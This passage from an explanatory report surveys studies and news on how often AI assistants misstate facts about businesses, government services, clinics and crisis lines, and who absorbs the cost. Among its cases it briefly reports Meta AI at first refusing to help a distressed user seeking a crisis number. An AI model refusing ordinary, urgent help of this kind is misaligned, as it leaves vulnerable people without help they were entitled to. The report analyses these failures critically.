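These percentages look small partly because the denominator includes facts that the answers omitted. Among the facts that an answer mentioned, about 6% were wrong in the first case (4 out of 71) and 11% in the second (6 out of 55). The researchers checked about 12 facts per answer, so a 4% error rate means about one wrong fact for every two answers.

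Answers drawn from a company's own site earned 60.4% of the available marks on pricing, against 36.9% for other answers, in comparisons that held the business, the agent and the type of question fixed. A fact that was right but imprecise earned half a mark. On setup instructions, the two groups scored 23.9% and 23.5%, because both left out most of what the researchers were looking for. In about 99% of attempts where an agent could not get what it needed from a company's site, it still answered, using other information it had found.

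Finder and colleagues treated a company's website as the truth, so an agent that repeated an old price from a neglected page was marked fully correct. Their grading also can't isolate overstatements. If Alder Street Clinic had been in the sample and an answer had called its blood-pressure checks free without adding "on Wednesdays", a grader might have marked the fact as partly right, or marked the price as right and the day as missing. Neither would have added to the 4%, even though the answer would mislead a patient who came on a Thursday. The sample also consisted largely of software and online-commerce companies, which tend to publish far more about their products online than a clinic or a pizzeria does.

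*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) covers a much wider range of topics. The study split 7,583 AI Overviews into 98,098 separate claims and compared each one with the pages Google cited. It found that 2,609 claims (2.7%) directly contradicted a cited page, or about one for every three overviews. Some of these were false alarms, because weather pages had changed between Google's answer and the researchers' check. The test also misses errors that an overview copied from its source, and the figure isn't specific to organizations.

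Research on shopping assistants gives examples of mistakes about terms but no overall rate. *Shopping Companion* (2026) examined 69 shopping tasks that GPT-5 had failed. In 27 of them, the model had claimed without confirmation that a product had a certain feature, such as being safe for pets, usually based on the product's title. *AgenticShop* (2026) reports that models with web search sometimes described products as within the user's budget when they cost more. Telling a model what the customer wants may make it more likely to say that a product has it.

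xFunnel, a marketing vendor, published error rates for questions about product features. Copilot gave wrong information 6% of the time, Perplexity 12% and Claude 3%, but Claude also answered "I don't know" 59% of the time. xFunnel counted how often each assistant "confirms the feature", which suggests that the features all existed. If so, an assistant that confirmed everything would have had a perfect score, and the test couldn't measure how often assistants promise customers something that a company doesn't sell.

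### Company profiles and brand facts

The most widely quoted figures on local businesses come from the *2026 Local Visibility Index* by SOCi, which sells marketing software to chains. The report covers 2,751 brands with about 350,000 US locations. It puts the accuracy of business profile information, such as addresses and opening hours, at 68.3% on ChatGPT, 68.0% on Perplexity and 100% on Gemini.

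The Gemini figure means very little because SOCi checked answers against Google Maps, which is also where Gemini gets its local information. If Google Maps listed the wrong closing time for a shop, SOCi would have scored Gemini as correct for repeating it and ChatGPT as wrong for giving the right time from the shop's own website.

The 68% for the other two is more informative, but individual details may be right more often than that. Suppose a profile has five fields and counts as accurate only if all five are right. If each field is right 93% of the time, independently of the others, then 0.93^5, or about 70%, of profiles will be accurate. About 30% of profiles would contain an error, but a customer who wanted only the phone number would get a wrong one 7% of the time. The figure also describes chains, which often employ people to keep their listings current, so family restaurants may do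 worse.

The marketing agency Seer Interactive studied what assistants said about its own brand, so unlike the other researchers, it knew the right answers. Between May 1 and June 9, 2026, it asked six AI products 1,562 questions about 87 of its attributes and collected 28,123 responses. The assistants often declined to answer. On average, 2.8% of all responses were wrong, or 4.1% excluding non-answers.

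AI Overviews had the highest share of wrong responses, at 5.7%. Claude had the lowest, at 1.1%, but it gave no answer 46.3% of the time. Not all non-answers were refusals. When Seer asked about marketing agencies in Philadelphia, it got a long list that left Seer out, which seems to have counted as no answer.

Seer's errors were concentrated in a few facts, like Pitenin's closed venues. A rate of 2.8% implies roughly 800 wrong responses. The assistants said 223 times that Seer had an office in San Diego, which it had closed. They also listed services it doesn't offer 109 times and got its headcount wrong 85 times. Those three errors make up about half of the total. A prospective client who asked about San Diego offices would have had a much higher than 2.8% chance of getting a wrong answer.

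Seer sells this kind of analysis, but a low error rate does little to help it sell more. The greater problem is that Seer is a favorable case. Unlike most clinics and restaurants, it has invested heavily in its visibility to AI, and its own website supplied 35% of the citations in the answers.

LLM Listed's *AI assistants confuse one in 20 companies with an entirely different business* (2026) is a press release that also announces a paid service for correcting what AI products say about companies. LLM Listed tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity on 250 companies in 20 industries. It reports that the assistants correctly identified a company's core purpose in 92% of responses, its headquarters in 85% and its founders in 70%, and that they left out important products or services in 28%.

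The release is unclear about what its 5% figure measures. Its opening says the assistants confused 5% of companies with other businesses, but its list of findings puts the 5% among figures that are shares of responses. If it is a share of companies, about 12 of the 250 were affected. If it is a share of responses, many more companies could have been affected, each only occasionally. LLM Listed also says that 23% of pricing answers gave specific figures, many of which "appeared speculative", but it doesn't say how many were wrong.

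The highest figure comes from Searchable, another company in the AI-visibility business. *London SMEs suffer AI misinformation in search tests* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Searchable tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini more than 13,000 times on 165 London businesses and found that they described 93% of the businesses inaccurately. Searchable checked the answers against LinkedIn profiles and the UK company register, looking for incomplete and missing information as well as false statements. The chatbots stated at least one false fact about 50% of the small and medium-sized businesses and 32% of the large ones.

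### Why the figures differ so much

Each study divides a different kind of error by a different total.

| Study | Share of what | Counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitenin | Mentions of venues | The venue has permanently closed | 0.75% |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Claims in AI Overviews | Contradicts a cited page | 2.7% |
| Seer Interactive | Responses about one agency | Wrong or outdated | 2.8% |
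| Finder and colleagues | Facts on a company's site | Stated wrongly | 4–6% |
| LLM Listed | Companies, or possibly responses | Confused with another business | 5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Recommended restaurants | No match among real local ones | About 24% for the newest models |
| SOCi | Business profiles | Differs from Google Maps | About 32% on ChatGPT and Perplexity |
| Lagonsin, on Searchable | Businesses | Any inaccuracy in the description | 93% |

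The same assistant behavior can produce very different error rates depending on whether errors are counted per response or per business. Searchable ran about 80 tests per business. If each test independently had a 0.9% chance of producing a false fact, about half of the businesses (1 − 0.991^80) would receive at least one. Real errors tend to cluster on particular businesses, so the actual rate per response was probably higher than 0.9%, but we can't tell from the headline by how much.

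*LocalSearchBench* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 900 questions about local services in nine Chinese cities. Most required several steps, such as finding a restaurant and then something else near it. The best model got 35.6% right. It could fail by searching badly or forgetting one of the user's conditions, so the other 64% isn't the rate at which it misdescribed businesses. The researchers, several of whom work for the Chinese delivery and local-services platform Meituan, had also rewritten the merchants' identifying details to protect their privacy.

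The studies agree more on which businesses are most affected. Searchable found more false facts about smaller firms, and LLM Listed says assistants were four times as likely to materially misunderstand local businesses as national brands. Both companies have small businesses as potential customers. Chen and colleagues don't, but they found the same pattern in neighborhoods with few online reviews. Seer's 2.8% is probably too low for a business like Alder Street Clinic.

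### What nobody has measured

These researchers relied on websites, registers and Google's listings, which can all be out of date. None of them phoned a large sample of local businesses to ask what they charge, when they open and what they require, and then compared the replies with what assistants tell customers. The error rate for the prices and policies of restaurants, repair shops and hairdressers is therefore unknown.

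The errors that cause the most trouble for front-line staff are among the least studied. Nobody has measured how often assistants drop a condition from an offer or describe an open business as closed. The closest thing to a count of invented services is a set of 109 responses about services that Seer doesn't provide, and it covers only that one agency.

Researchers wrote all the questions, guessing at what customers ask. OpenAI and Google have the real questions but haven't published how many concern particular businesses or how many of the answers were wrong. Without those numbers, nobody can turn an error rate into a count of misinformed customers. A 3% error rate on a question a clinic's patients ask every day would cause its receptionist more trouble than a 50% rate on one they never ask.

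Every figure here also describes general assistants or the models behind them. Businesses that run their own chatbots have the transcripts and know their own prices, so they could measure their chatbots' errors more easily than any outside researcher. None of these studies includes a count made by such a business.

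## How often do they misstate clinics and public services?

Governments publish most of their rules, so researchers can check what a chatbot says about a benefit or a tax deadline without phoning anyone. Information about clinics is harder to check because facts such as which therapists accept which insurance are scattered across many sites and directories. Researchers have found many errors in both areas, but none of their figures measures how often chatbots misdescribe a particular clinic or tax office.

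### Questions about UK government services

In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on questions about the UK government. The team, from the Open Data Institute in London and several American institutions, copied 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the government's main website. They then had a language model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, invent people of various ages, jobs and regions and write questions those people might ask, such as how to find out whether a council in Wales provides pest control. Qwen also wrote a reference answer to each question, using only the text of the page. The dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 question-answer pairs.

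The 11 models apparently answered from stored knowledge without web search, since Majithia and colleagues list adding search as future work. An assistant that can search might give better answers. Seven of the models answered 7,355 of the questions, and four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500.

To score the answers, the researchers first used a small classifier to set abstentions aside. A language model then split each remaining answer into single claims, so "You can apply online or by post" would become two. The researchers had already split the reference answers in the same way. The same model then compared each claim with the reference answer and marked it as supported only if the reference substantiated it.

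Let K be the number of facts in the reference answer, K̂ the number of claims in the model's answer, and S the number of those claims that the judge marks as supported. Then

precision = S/K̂,

recall = min(S/K, 1),

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the model's claims that the reference supports. Recall is a rough measure of how much of the reference the answer covers, and it can't go above 1. F1@K is low if either is low. Suppose the reference has 10 facts and the model makes 12 claims, of which the judge marks 9 as supported. Precision is 9/12 (0.75), recall is 9/10 (0.9), and F1@K is 1.35/1.65 (about 0.82).

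When the models had no sample answers to imitate, their mean scores ranged from 0.745 to 0.873. The table shows five of the 11.

| Model | Mean F1@K | Median F1@K | Extra claims per answer | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.873 | 0.923 | 16.6 | 0.38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.923 | 8.4 | 0.71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 5.4 | 0.80% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 14.2 | 0.20% |
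| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 5.7 | 1.37% |

No model abstained more often than Kimi K2. The models almost never declined to answer, even though they got some answers badly wrong. A low abstention rate isn't a fault in itself, since every question came from a page that answered it and a model that knew gov.uk perfectly would never need to abstain. The models also made 5 to 17 more claims per answer than the reference did, although the researchers had told them to be concise.

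The means don't show the split between good answers and very bad ones. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored above 0.95, but its mean was 0.81 and its standard deviation was 0.33. Those figures would be consistent with about one answer in seven scoring close to zero and the rest averaging about 0.95. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower median but a much smaller spread, so its users would probably get fewer very bad answers.

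The Open Data Institute published some of the errors. GPT-OSS-20B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, wrongly described Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died, as available only to guardians of a child who had died. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly listed a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. In an answer to a pregnant woman, Qwen3-32B overstated where the Sure Start Maternity Grant is available by including Scotland. The same model gave a small charity the standard tax-return deadline without establishing its legal form, which determines what return the charity must file and when.

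### How can such long answers score so well?

The reference answers average about 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, which is room for perhaps a dozen facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 17 more claims than the reference. If an answer made one claim for each of 12 reference facts and added 17 claims that the reference doesn't contain, its precision would be 12/29, or 0.41, its recall would be 1, and its F1@K would be 0.59. Claude's mean F1@K was 0.87. For an answer with 17 unsupported claims to score that well, the reference would need about 57 facts, which is too many to fit in 80 words.

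The researchers limited answers to roughly 750 words, so a few very long answers can't account for the gap by raising the average number of claims without affecting most scores.

The judge must therefore have marked far more claims as supported than the reference has facts. Some of the surplus may be repetition. The paper says F1@K penalizes redundancy, but under its formula a model would score a perfect 1 by outputting one correct fact ten times against a reference with ten facts. The judge may also have accepted claims that merely sounded consistent with the reference.

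The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also one of the 11 tested. It scored higher than the much newer Gemini 3 Flash and ChatGPT 5.2, and Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favored its own answers. They had people check 100 outputs from various stages of the scoring. They report only minor disagreement with the judge but don't give an agreement rate.

The reference answers have problems too. One sample tells an employer that a refund will usually take three weeks but "can take up to 10 days" if she provides her bank details, which wrongly implies that ten days is the longer wait. Qwen had also made this employer a girl under 18. Three people reviewed the same 100 pairs twice and the team changed its instructions to Qwen, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 100 answers were wrong. The references also go out of date as gov.uk changes, so a model could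 lose marks for giving this year's benefit rate instead of last year's.

A lenient judge makes the scores too high, while a short or outdated reference makes them too low because it can omit true claims. A score of 0.87 therefore doesn't mean that 87% of Claude's claims were right. The specific errors are better evidence, since anyone can check them against gov.uk.

The same caution applies to the Open Data Institute's statement that accuracy fell when researchers made the models more concise. Six models made fewer claims after seeing three sample answers, and five of the six scored lower, by between 0.006 and 0.045. But longer answers reach full recall more easily, so a model can score lower by leaving things out even if everything it says is correct.

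The think tank Demos tested consumer products rather than bare models, asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and the companion app Replika about UK elections. Factual errors appeared in 34.1% of the responses, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*. Some products gave the wrong election date or were wrong about whether voters needed to bring identification. Others invented a candidate or a scandal, which isn't an error about a public service. Reliability varied a lot between products, so 34.1% is probably not a good estimate for any one of them.

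### Governments' own chatbots

A government's own chatbot should be easier to get right, since the government writes the rules and chooses the documents. The UK added one to its official app in May 2026 (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026), but New York City and Canada have longer track records.

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in fall 2023 to help business owners with city rules. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found that it described some illegal business practices as legal. It said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. It also said shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

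New York City left its chatbot online after the errors became public, as Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press days later in *New York City's AI chatbot*. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) noted a new warning on the site not to use the responses as legal or professional advice. Mayor Eric Adams said the city would fix the problems. The city improved some answers and seems to have limited which questions the chatbot would take.

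His successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and listed it as a possible budget saving. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The city had taken it down by February 4, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), and its page read "beta test has ended". City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed in July that it was gone.

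The reporters published examples of wrong answers but no error rate. The examples are still damning because the business owners the chatbot was supposed to serve would ordinarily ask such questions. However, the examples come from a 2023–2024 product, so they don't show how a chatbot built today would perform.

One of the few comparisons with human staff comes from Canada. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, auditors phoned the country's tax agency 167 times between February and May 2025 with general questions. Staff accurately answered 17% of the questions about individual taxes, 54% of those about business taxes and 56% of those about benefits. The average call lasted 50 minutes, more than half of it spent waiting for someone to pick up.

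The agency also had a chatbot, Charlie, which followed rules instead of generating text. It answered correctly about a third of the time, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) gives the score as two out of six questions, compared with five out of six for publicly available AI tools.

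A test of six questions can't settle much. The agency's internal testing had put Charlie's accuracy at about 70%, and a chatbot with that accuracy would get two or fewer of six questions right about 7% of the time. Still, the comparison is a reason not to judge assistants by a standard that the official phone line doesn't meet. A Canadian who called the tax agency about her own return instead of using ChatGPT might well have gotten a worse answer.

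In November 2025 the agency replaced Charlie with a generative version. It says the new version was "approximately 90%" accurate in tests before release, but that it can't confirm the accuracy of real conversations without reviewing every one. A random sample would be enough to estimate it. If tax specialists checked 400 randomly chosen answers and found 90% correct, the true figure would very likely be within about three percentage points of that.

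### Clinics and therapists

Ibrahim and Zaki's searches, described in the previous section, showed how many recommended doctors could be matched to a register, but a patient also needs to know whether the doctor treats her condition and takes her insurance.

In *Using AI to enhance healthcare resource management and allocation*, Ahmadi, Baudry and colleagues (2026) compiled a database of 1,615 entries on autism services in Alabama, including therapists, schools, charities and public agencies. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude to find providers who met several conditions at once. One request was for an occupational therapist and a speech therapist in Huntsville who accept Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and work with 20-year-olds. A recommendation counted as correct only if it met every condition.

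In the paper, ChatGPT scored 43% to 58% across three requests, Gemini 38% to 52%, Copilot 34% to 49%, and Claude 0% to 3%. These are ordinary F1 scores, which combine the share of an assistant's recommendations that are correct with the share of all suitable providers that it finds.

An assistant can get a low F1 score without saying anything false. If ten therapists in Huntsville meet the conditions and an assistant names three of them and nobody else, its precision is 100%, its recall is 30%, and its F1 score is 46%. ChatGPT scored about the same. Claude scored zero on the Huntsville request after suggesting that the user contact Alabama Medicaid, search online or ask local universities. This advice doesn't help a busy social worker much, but it doesn't misstate anything about a clinic.

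ChatGPT also recommended some providers who weren't in Alabama or didn't specialize in autism, and Copilot suggested services that weren't available in the state. The researchers gave Gemini the same Huntsville request five times and got five different answers. One listed three centers that supposedly took Medicaid and worked with 20-year-olds, although the name of one, Pediatric Therapy Link, suggests that it treats children. Another listed centers with their addresses and told the user to call and confirm that they took Medicaid for someone of that age. The second answer is safer because a map listing can establish a center's address, but only the center can confirm which patients and insurance it accepts.

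The scoring may also hide the mistakes that patients would notice most. The paper reports that a keyword-based chatbot the team built made seven correct matches, two partly correct ones and one incorrect one on simple requests, and gives its precision as 87.5%. That is seven out of eight, so it leaves out the partly correct matches. Counting them as errors would lower the precision to 70%. A partly correct match could be a therapist in the right city who doesn't take the patient's insurance, and the patient might find that out only at the front desk. If the team scored the general assistants the same way, the paper's method also overstates their precision.

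Ahmadi and colleagues ran no tests of statistical significance and concede that some of their numbers reflect "qualitative assessments". They were also comparing the assistants with their own chatbots. They collected their data in February 2024 and don't say which versions of the assistants they used, so the scores are probably a poor guide to current products. They took providers' details from websites, directories and state documents, so if a therapist had stopped accepting Medicaid without updating her website, an assistant that repeated the website would have got full marks.

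### Police numbers and crisis lines

Assistants also get phone numbers wrong, even though these are easier to check than insurance policies. When a KTVQ reporter looked into the wrong police numbers in Billings, Google's AI Overview first highlighted a number that was out of service. A slightly different search produced the orthodontist's number. The two different errors suggest that Google wasn't simply copying one bad page.

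The correct number was further down the results, and the Billings police advised people to scroll to it, but many won't. AARP, which reported the similar mix-up in Salem, Oregon, cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people who saw an AI summary were about half as likely to click on a search result. AARP also mentions that AI Overviews have given scammers' numbers to people looking for customer service, which is worse than reaching a campus store. Nobody has checked how many police departments have this problem.

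More researchers have tested crisis lines, which support people considering suicide. In *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, Robert Hart, a reporter in London, describes telling several chatbots in late 2025 that he was struggling and asking for a number to call. ChatGPT and Gemini immediately gave correct UK numbers. Claude, DeepSeek and Character.AI directed him to US lines, though some of them added a few international numbers or asked where he was. Claude could work out his location when he asked it to, but hadn't used that information in its answer. Meta AI refused to help at first and later offered services in Florida. Meta blamed a technical glitch, which it said it had fixed.

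Giving a US crisis number to someone in London is an overstatement, since the number is correct only for people in the United States.

Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland found the same problem in a larger test of 29 chatbots. Twenty-three suggested emergency care, and 18 of those first gave phone numbers for another country, according to Scienceline. Even after the researchers supplied a location, only just over half of the apps gave the right number, according to the university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. These figures count every app equally, but far more people use ChatGPT than a little-known wellness app, so the share of users who get a wrong number could be much lower.

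Other errors had nothing to do with location. The news site Futurism tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and found that it often gave wrong crisis numbers. Some had the wrong number of digits, so they were almost certainly made up. Rufus represents Amazon when it describes Amazon's services, but here it was describing an outside organization, as a general assistant would.

In a study led by the research organization RAND, ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated US hotline number instead of the current one, 988, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. The outdated number may have been harmless, since Hart's article lists the hotline's original ten-digit number as still working. If ChatGPT gave that number, callers would have got through.

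### Why these errors can cost more

Stefanina's could have honored the false specials and lost a few dollars on each pizza. A benefits office can't do the same, because it has to follow the law on who qualifies. If a woman in Scotland applies for the Sure Start Maternity Grant on a chatbot's advice, the office has to turn her down, even if she has already spent money she expected to get back.

Taxpayers can't switch to another tax agency as they could to another shop, and an honest mistake doesn't necessarily excuse them. David Rotfleisch, a Canadian tax lawyer, says that people who file incorrectly after bad advice from the tax agency's own call center have no legal recourse, according to CJME. He was talking about advice from human staff, but it's hard to see why someone who relied on ChatGPT would be better off. Bad advice can also hurt people other than the person who follows it. If a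 New York restaurant owner had followed MyCity's advice on tips, he would have broken the law and his waiters would have lost part of their pay.

Someone who reaches an orthodontist instead of the police will probably search again, but even a short delay in reaching a crisis line can be dangerous. Ashleigh Golden, the chief clinical officer of a health technology company, told Hart that someone in a crisis may be unable to work around an unhelpful answer and may stop looking for help.

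Wrong answers about public services can also be harder to discover. Stefanina's staff learned about the false specials because customers came in and asked for them. But someone raising an orphaned child who wrongly reads that she can't get Guardian's Allowance has no reason to contact the benefits office. She may go without the money for years, and the office will have no complaint to investigate.

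## Who bears the cost when an answer is wrong?

When a general-purpose assistant misdescribes an organization, the users who believe the answer and the staff who have to correct it bear most of the burden. The organization may also lose customers or take on extra work. The developer seldom pays anything, although it can sometimes prevent the error more cheaply than anyone else.

### Restaurant staff

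A customer at Stefanina's, a Missouri restaurant, asked Eva Gannon, whose family owns it, for a special she didn't recognize. She checked with the other managers. Gannon told KTVI (2025), a St. Louis television station, that the customer had read about the special at the top of a Google search but couldn't get the same answer again.

More customers followed, and on August 12 the restaurant published its Facebook post asking people not to rely on Google's AI. Reporters heard about two deals in particular, a large pizza for the price of a small and a second pizza for $4. Gannon denied both in WSB-TV's *Restaurant is fighting fake deals generated by Google AI*.

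At least one of the deals was real, but only on Wednesdays. The restaurant's own Facebook page advertised a large pizza for the price of a small one on that day, according to Midwest Frontier AI Consulting's *Three Ways Customers Learn About Your Business from Google AI*. Gannon told KTVI that in 25 years the restaurant had "only ever done it" on Wednesdays. The station cut the quotation just before those words, so it isn't clear which deal she meant.

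The answer about the large pizza therefore probably overstated the offer by leaving out the day. The $4 pizza is harder to classify because it could be a fabrication or a very outdated answer. Gannon said the restaurant had never offered it, but she also said that if the restaurant had ever published the specials customers were asking for, it was 10, 20 or even 30 years ago.

If a server tells a customer on a Thursday that Google made up a deal, the customer can open Facebook and find several posts about it. Midwest Frontier AI Consulting advises businesses to explain when such a deal applies rather than call it fake. It also doubts that asking customers to avoid Google's AI will work, since many of them think they are just googling.

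The restaurant's owners pay for the time servers spend on these conversations, but only the servers get yelled at.

### Librarians and archivists

A server knows the menu and can correct a customer in a minute, but a librarian may have to search for a document before she can say it doesn't exist.

The Library of Virginia, the state's library and archive, estimates that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email, according to Vergano's December 2025 Scientific American article, *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*. Only some of these questions contain invented citations. Some of those ask for published works, which a librarian can look up in catalogs and databases. Others ask for a letter or record that would exist in only one copy, and Sarah Falls, the library's chief of researcher engagement, said her staff find it "much harder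 to prove" that such an item isn't real.

In a 2026 blog post, the Library of Virginia reported that the number of such emails was growing and called the resulting searches "time-consuming and ultimately fruitless". Even published works can be hard to rule out. Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at Michigan State University's libraries, told WCMU (2026), a Michigan public broadcaster, that she can't prove that an article doesn't exist. She can only say where she would expect to find it and that it isn't there.

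The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) runs archives that many historians use. Its *Important notice*, also from December 2025, warns researchers that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even whole platforms. It adds that a missing record doesn't mean the ICRC is withholding information. An archivist may therefore waste time searching for an invented file and then have to deal with a researcher who suspects the ICRC of withholding it.

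AI assistants sometimes abstain, though not reliably. They did so for about a third of the questions the marketing agency Seer Interactive asked about itself. The ICRC therefore goes too far in claiming that generative AI tools always produce an answer and can't indicate that no information exists.

Many of the requests that reach librarians come from chatbot errors about something other than the library. If ChatGPT invents a journal article and a student asks the nearest librarian for a copy, the librarian does the same work as if ChatGPT had wrongly said that the Library of Virginia holds a certain letter. *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, a beSpacific repost of a 404 Media article, reports that patrons at one public library asked for books from a reading list that a freelance writer had produced with AI and hadn't checked.

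One librarian expected the requests to decline as more people learned that chatbots invent references. "I was wrong. The requests keep coming," she wrote in Information Today in March 2026.

Libraries can pass some of the work back to researchers. Falls said the Library of Virginia would ask researchers to vet their sources and disclose any that came from AI, and would probably limit the time its staff spend on verification. Hagley's *AI for Archival Research?* similarly asks people who find something through AI to confirm it in the archive's own databases before relying on it. These policies protect staff, but a time limit also affects researchers whose citations are real but hard to trace.

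Some users check chatbot answers themselves. A family historian used Google's Gemini to look for the wills of three men named Beaton and found two of them in the catalogue of the UK's National Archives. For the third, Gemini gave her four different reference numbers, according to Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *My ‘methodology’ was a series of errors*. She looked them up in the catalogue, and they were false. She lost time, but she hadn't sent an archivist to look for the will.

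### Travelers

Two tourists in Peru paid nearly $160 to get to a rural road from which they planned to hike to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, a local guide, told the BBC in an interview relayed by ZME Science that he had to tell them the canyon didn't exist. The name combined two unrelated places. ChatGPT had described the canyon to them in detail, according to Which?'s *AI can help plan a cheaper holiday*. The tourists paid for the wasted trip and could have been in physical danger in the Andes, although the error didn't concern an organization.

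Tourists in Tasmania went looking for hot springs at Weldborough, a small town that has none. The source was an AI-generated article on the website of a tour operator, Tasmania Tours, though people often tell the story as one about chatbots. The article described the springs as a "tranquil haven". Euronews (2026) reports that a group of 24 drivers made a detour to find them.

Much of the burden fell on Kristy Probert, who owns the Weldborough Hotel and had nothing to do with the article. She began getting calls in September 2025. She told CNN that she was soon taking about five a day, and that at least two or three people were turning up at the hotel each day (Ralphs, 2026, *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*).

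The tour operator also suffered. Its owner, Scott Hennessey, had outsourced the company's marketing and usually reviewed each post, but this one went up while he was abroad. The company told CNN that the online abuse and damage to its reputation had been "absolutely soul-destroying". In this case the publisher was harmed by its own error, because everyone could see whose website it was on. Google's name appears on an AI Overview too, but customers at Stefanina's blamed the restaurant.

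### Callers who reach a scammer

Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, needed a shuttle to his cruise ship in Venice. He couldn't find Royal Caribbean's phone number in its app, so he searched Google, where an AI Overview highlighted a number. The person who answered knew the shuttle's price and pickup points and offered to waive some fees. Rivlin gave his card details and agreed to pay $768. Two suspicious charges appeared the next day, according to The Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025). Rivlin canceled the card and got the charges reversed, but he was still watching for identity theft after his trip.

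Scammers post their own number on review sites and message boards as though it were a company's customer service line. If the number appears often enough, a search system may treat it as correct. The Post's reporter found that Google and ChatGPT both gave the number that fooled Rivlin as the customer service line for other cruise companies, including Disney.

A company with no phone line is exposed to the same fraud. Someone in India who wanted to reach Swiggy Instamart, a grocery delivery service, called a number from an AI Overview. The person who answered asked him to share his screen and accept a request for money. Swiggy Instamart offers support only by chat, according to Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*, so there was no correct number for Google to find.

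Refunds can make these losses look smaller than they are. Rivlin got his money back, but someone else in the payment chain may have had to cover the charges. People who pay by bank transfer often have less protection than those who pay by credit card.

### Organizations

Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into music that users can play back and edit. In 2025 its founder, Adrian Holovaty, noticed screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in its error logs. The conversations contained guitar music written with ordinary keyboard characters, a format called ASCII tablature that Soundslice had never supported.

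In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) writes that he was mystified for weeks by images people were uploading to Soundslice. He then tried ChatGPT himself and discovered that it was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import their tablature. PC Gamer reports that he told 404 Media about 5 to 10 of these images arrived each day for a month or two. That would be between 150 and 600 failed uploads, many from new users who had a bad first experience of the site.

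Holovaty considered adding disclaimers telling users to ignore what ChatGPT said. Instead, Soundslice built the importer, which had been near the bottom of his list of software to write that year. He was happy to add something useful but felt that "our hand was forced in a weird way".

Soundslice's decision to write the importer made business sense. The software developer Simon Willison, in a post also titled *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, thought adding the feature was easier than getting OpenAI to correct ChatGPT. The importer also turned a stream of disappointed visitors into potential customers, and Soundslice had to write it only once. Stefanina's could have made the misstatement about it true by offering its Wednesday deal all week, but it would have lost money on every large pizza.

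Anna Mae's, an Ontario bakery, had to keep telling customers that it wasn't closing, and Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, says it lost contracts because Google's AI falsely reported a lawsuit against it. When an organization's own chatbot is wrong, the consequences can be more direct. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger, and the coding company Cursor had to apologize for a policy its support bot had invented.

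Organizations also spend time and money checking chatbot answers about them. Clearmark Digital, a marketing firm, tells owners to spend 20 minutes asking ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini about their business, checking Google's results, and writing down every mistake. A monthly check would take four hours a year. But the answers change from one attempt to the next, so a short check can easily miss an error. Seer Interactive collected more than 28,000 responses to study chatbot answers about one agency, far more than a restaurant owner could collect by hand.

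This has created a market for monitoring and correction. Several of the companies that reported the error rates described earlier sell these services, including Ahrefs, Norly and LLM Listed. A business that subscribes pays even if the assistants have never made a mistake about it. The sellers profit from the problem, although a useful service could save a business more than it costs.

### How many hours does it take?

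No published survey or time study appears to measure the hours or money that organizations spend correcting what assistants tell their customers. The closest evidence is limited and comes from libraries. *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?* analyzes 19 comments that library workers posted on Reddit in April 2026. It concludes that AI is shifting librarians' work toward time-consuming verification, but so small a sample can't show how much time this takes. In 2025, researchers at SUNY Brockport, a public university in New York State, began surveying academic library workers about requests for nonexistent articles, according to a notice by Edwards (2025) in *Call for Participation*. Their results don't appear to be public yet.

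Mousicos (2026), in *Survey*, reports that small and medium-sized businesses spend 26% of the time AI saves them reviewing its output. That figure doesn't measure the burden on organizations that chatbots describe incorrectly. The businesses were checking text they had requested and benefited from, while a receptionist who corrects a stranger's ChatGPT answer didn't ask for it and saves no time.

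An illustration with invented numbers shows how the cost could build up. Suppose 2,000 people read that a first visit to Alder Street Clinic costs $70, when it costs $90. If 5% of them act on the answer, 100 people call, book or turn up expecting the lower price. Suppose half of those raise it with the staff and each conversation takes six minutes. The staff time is

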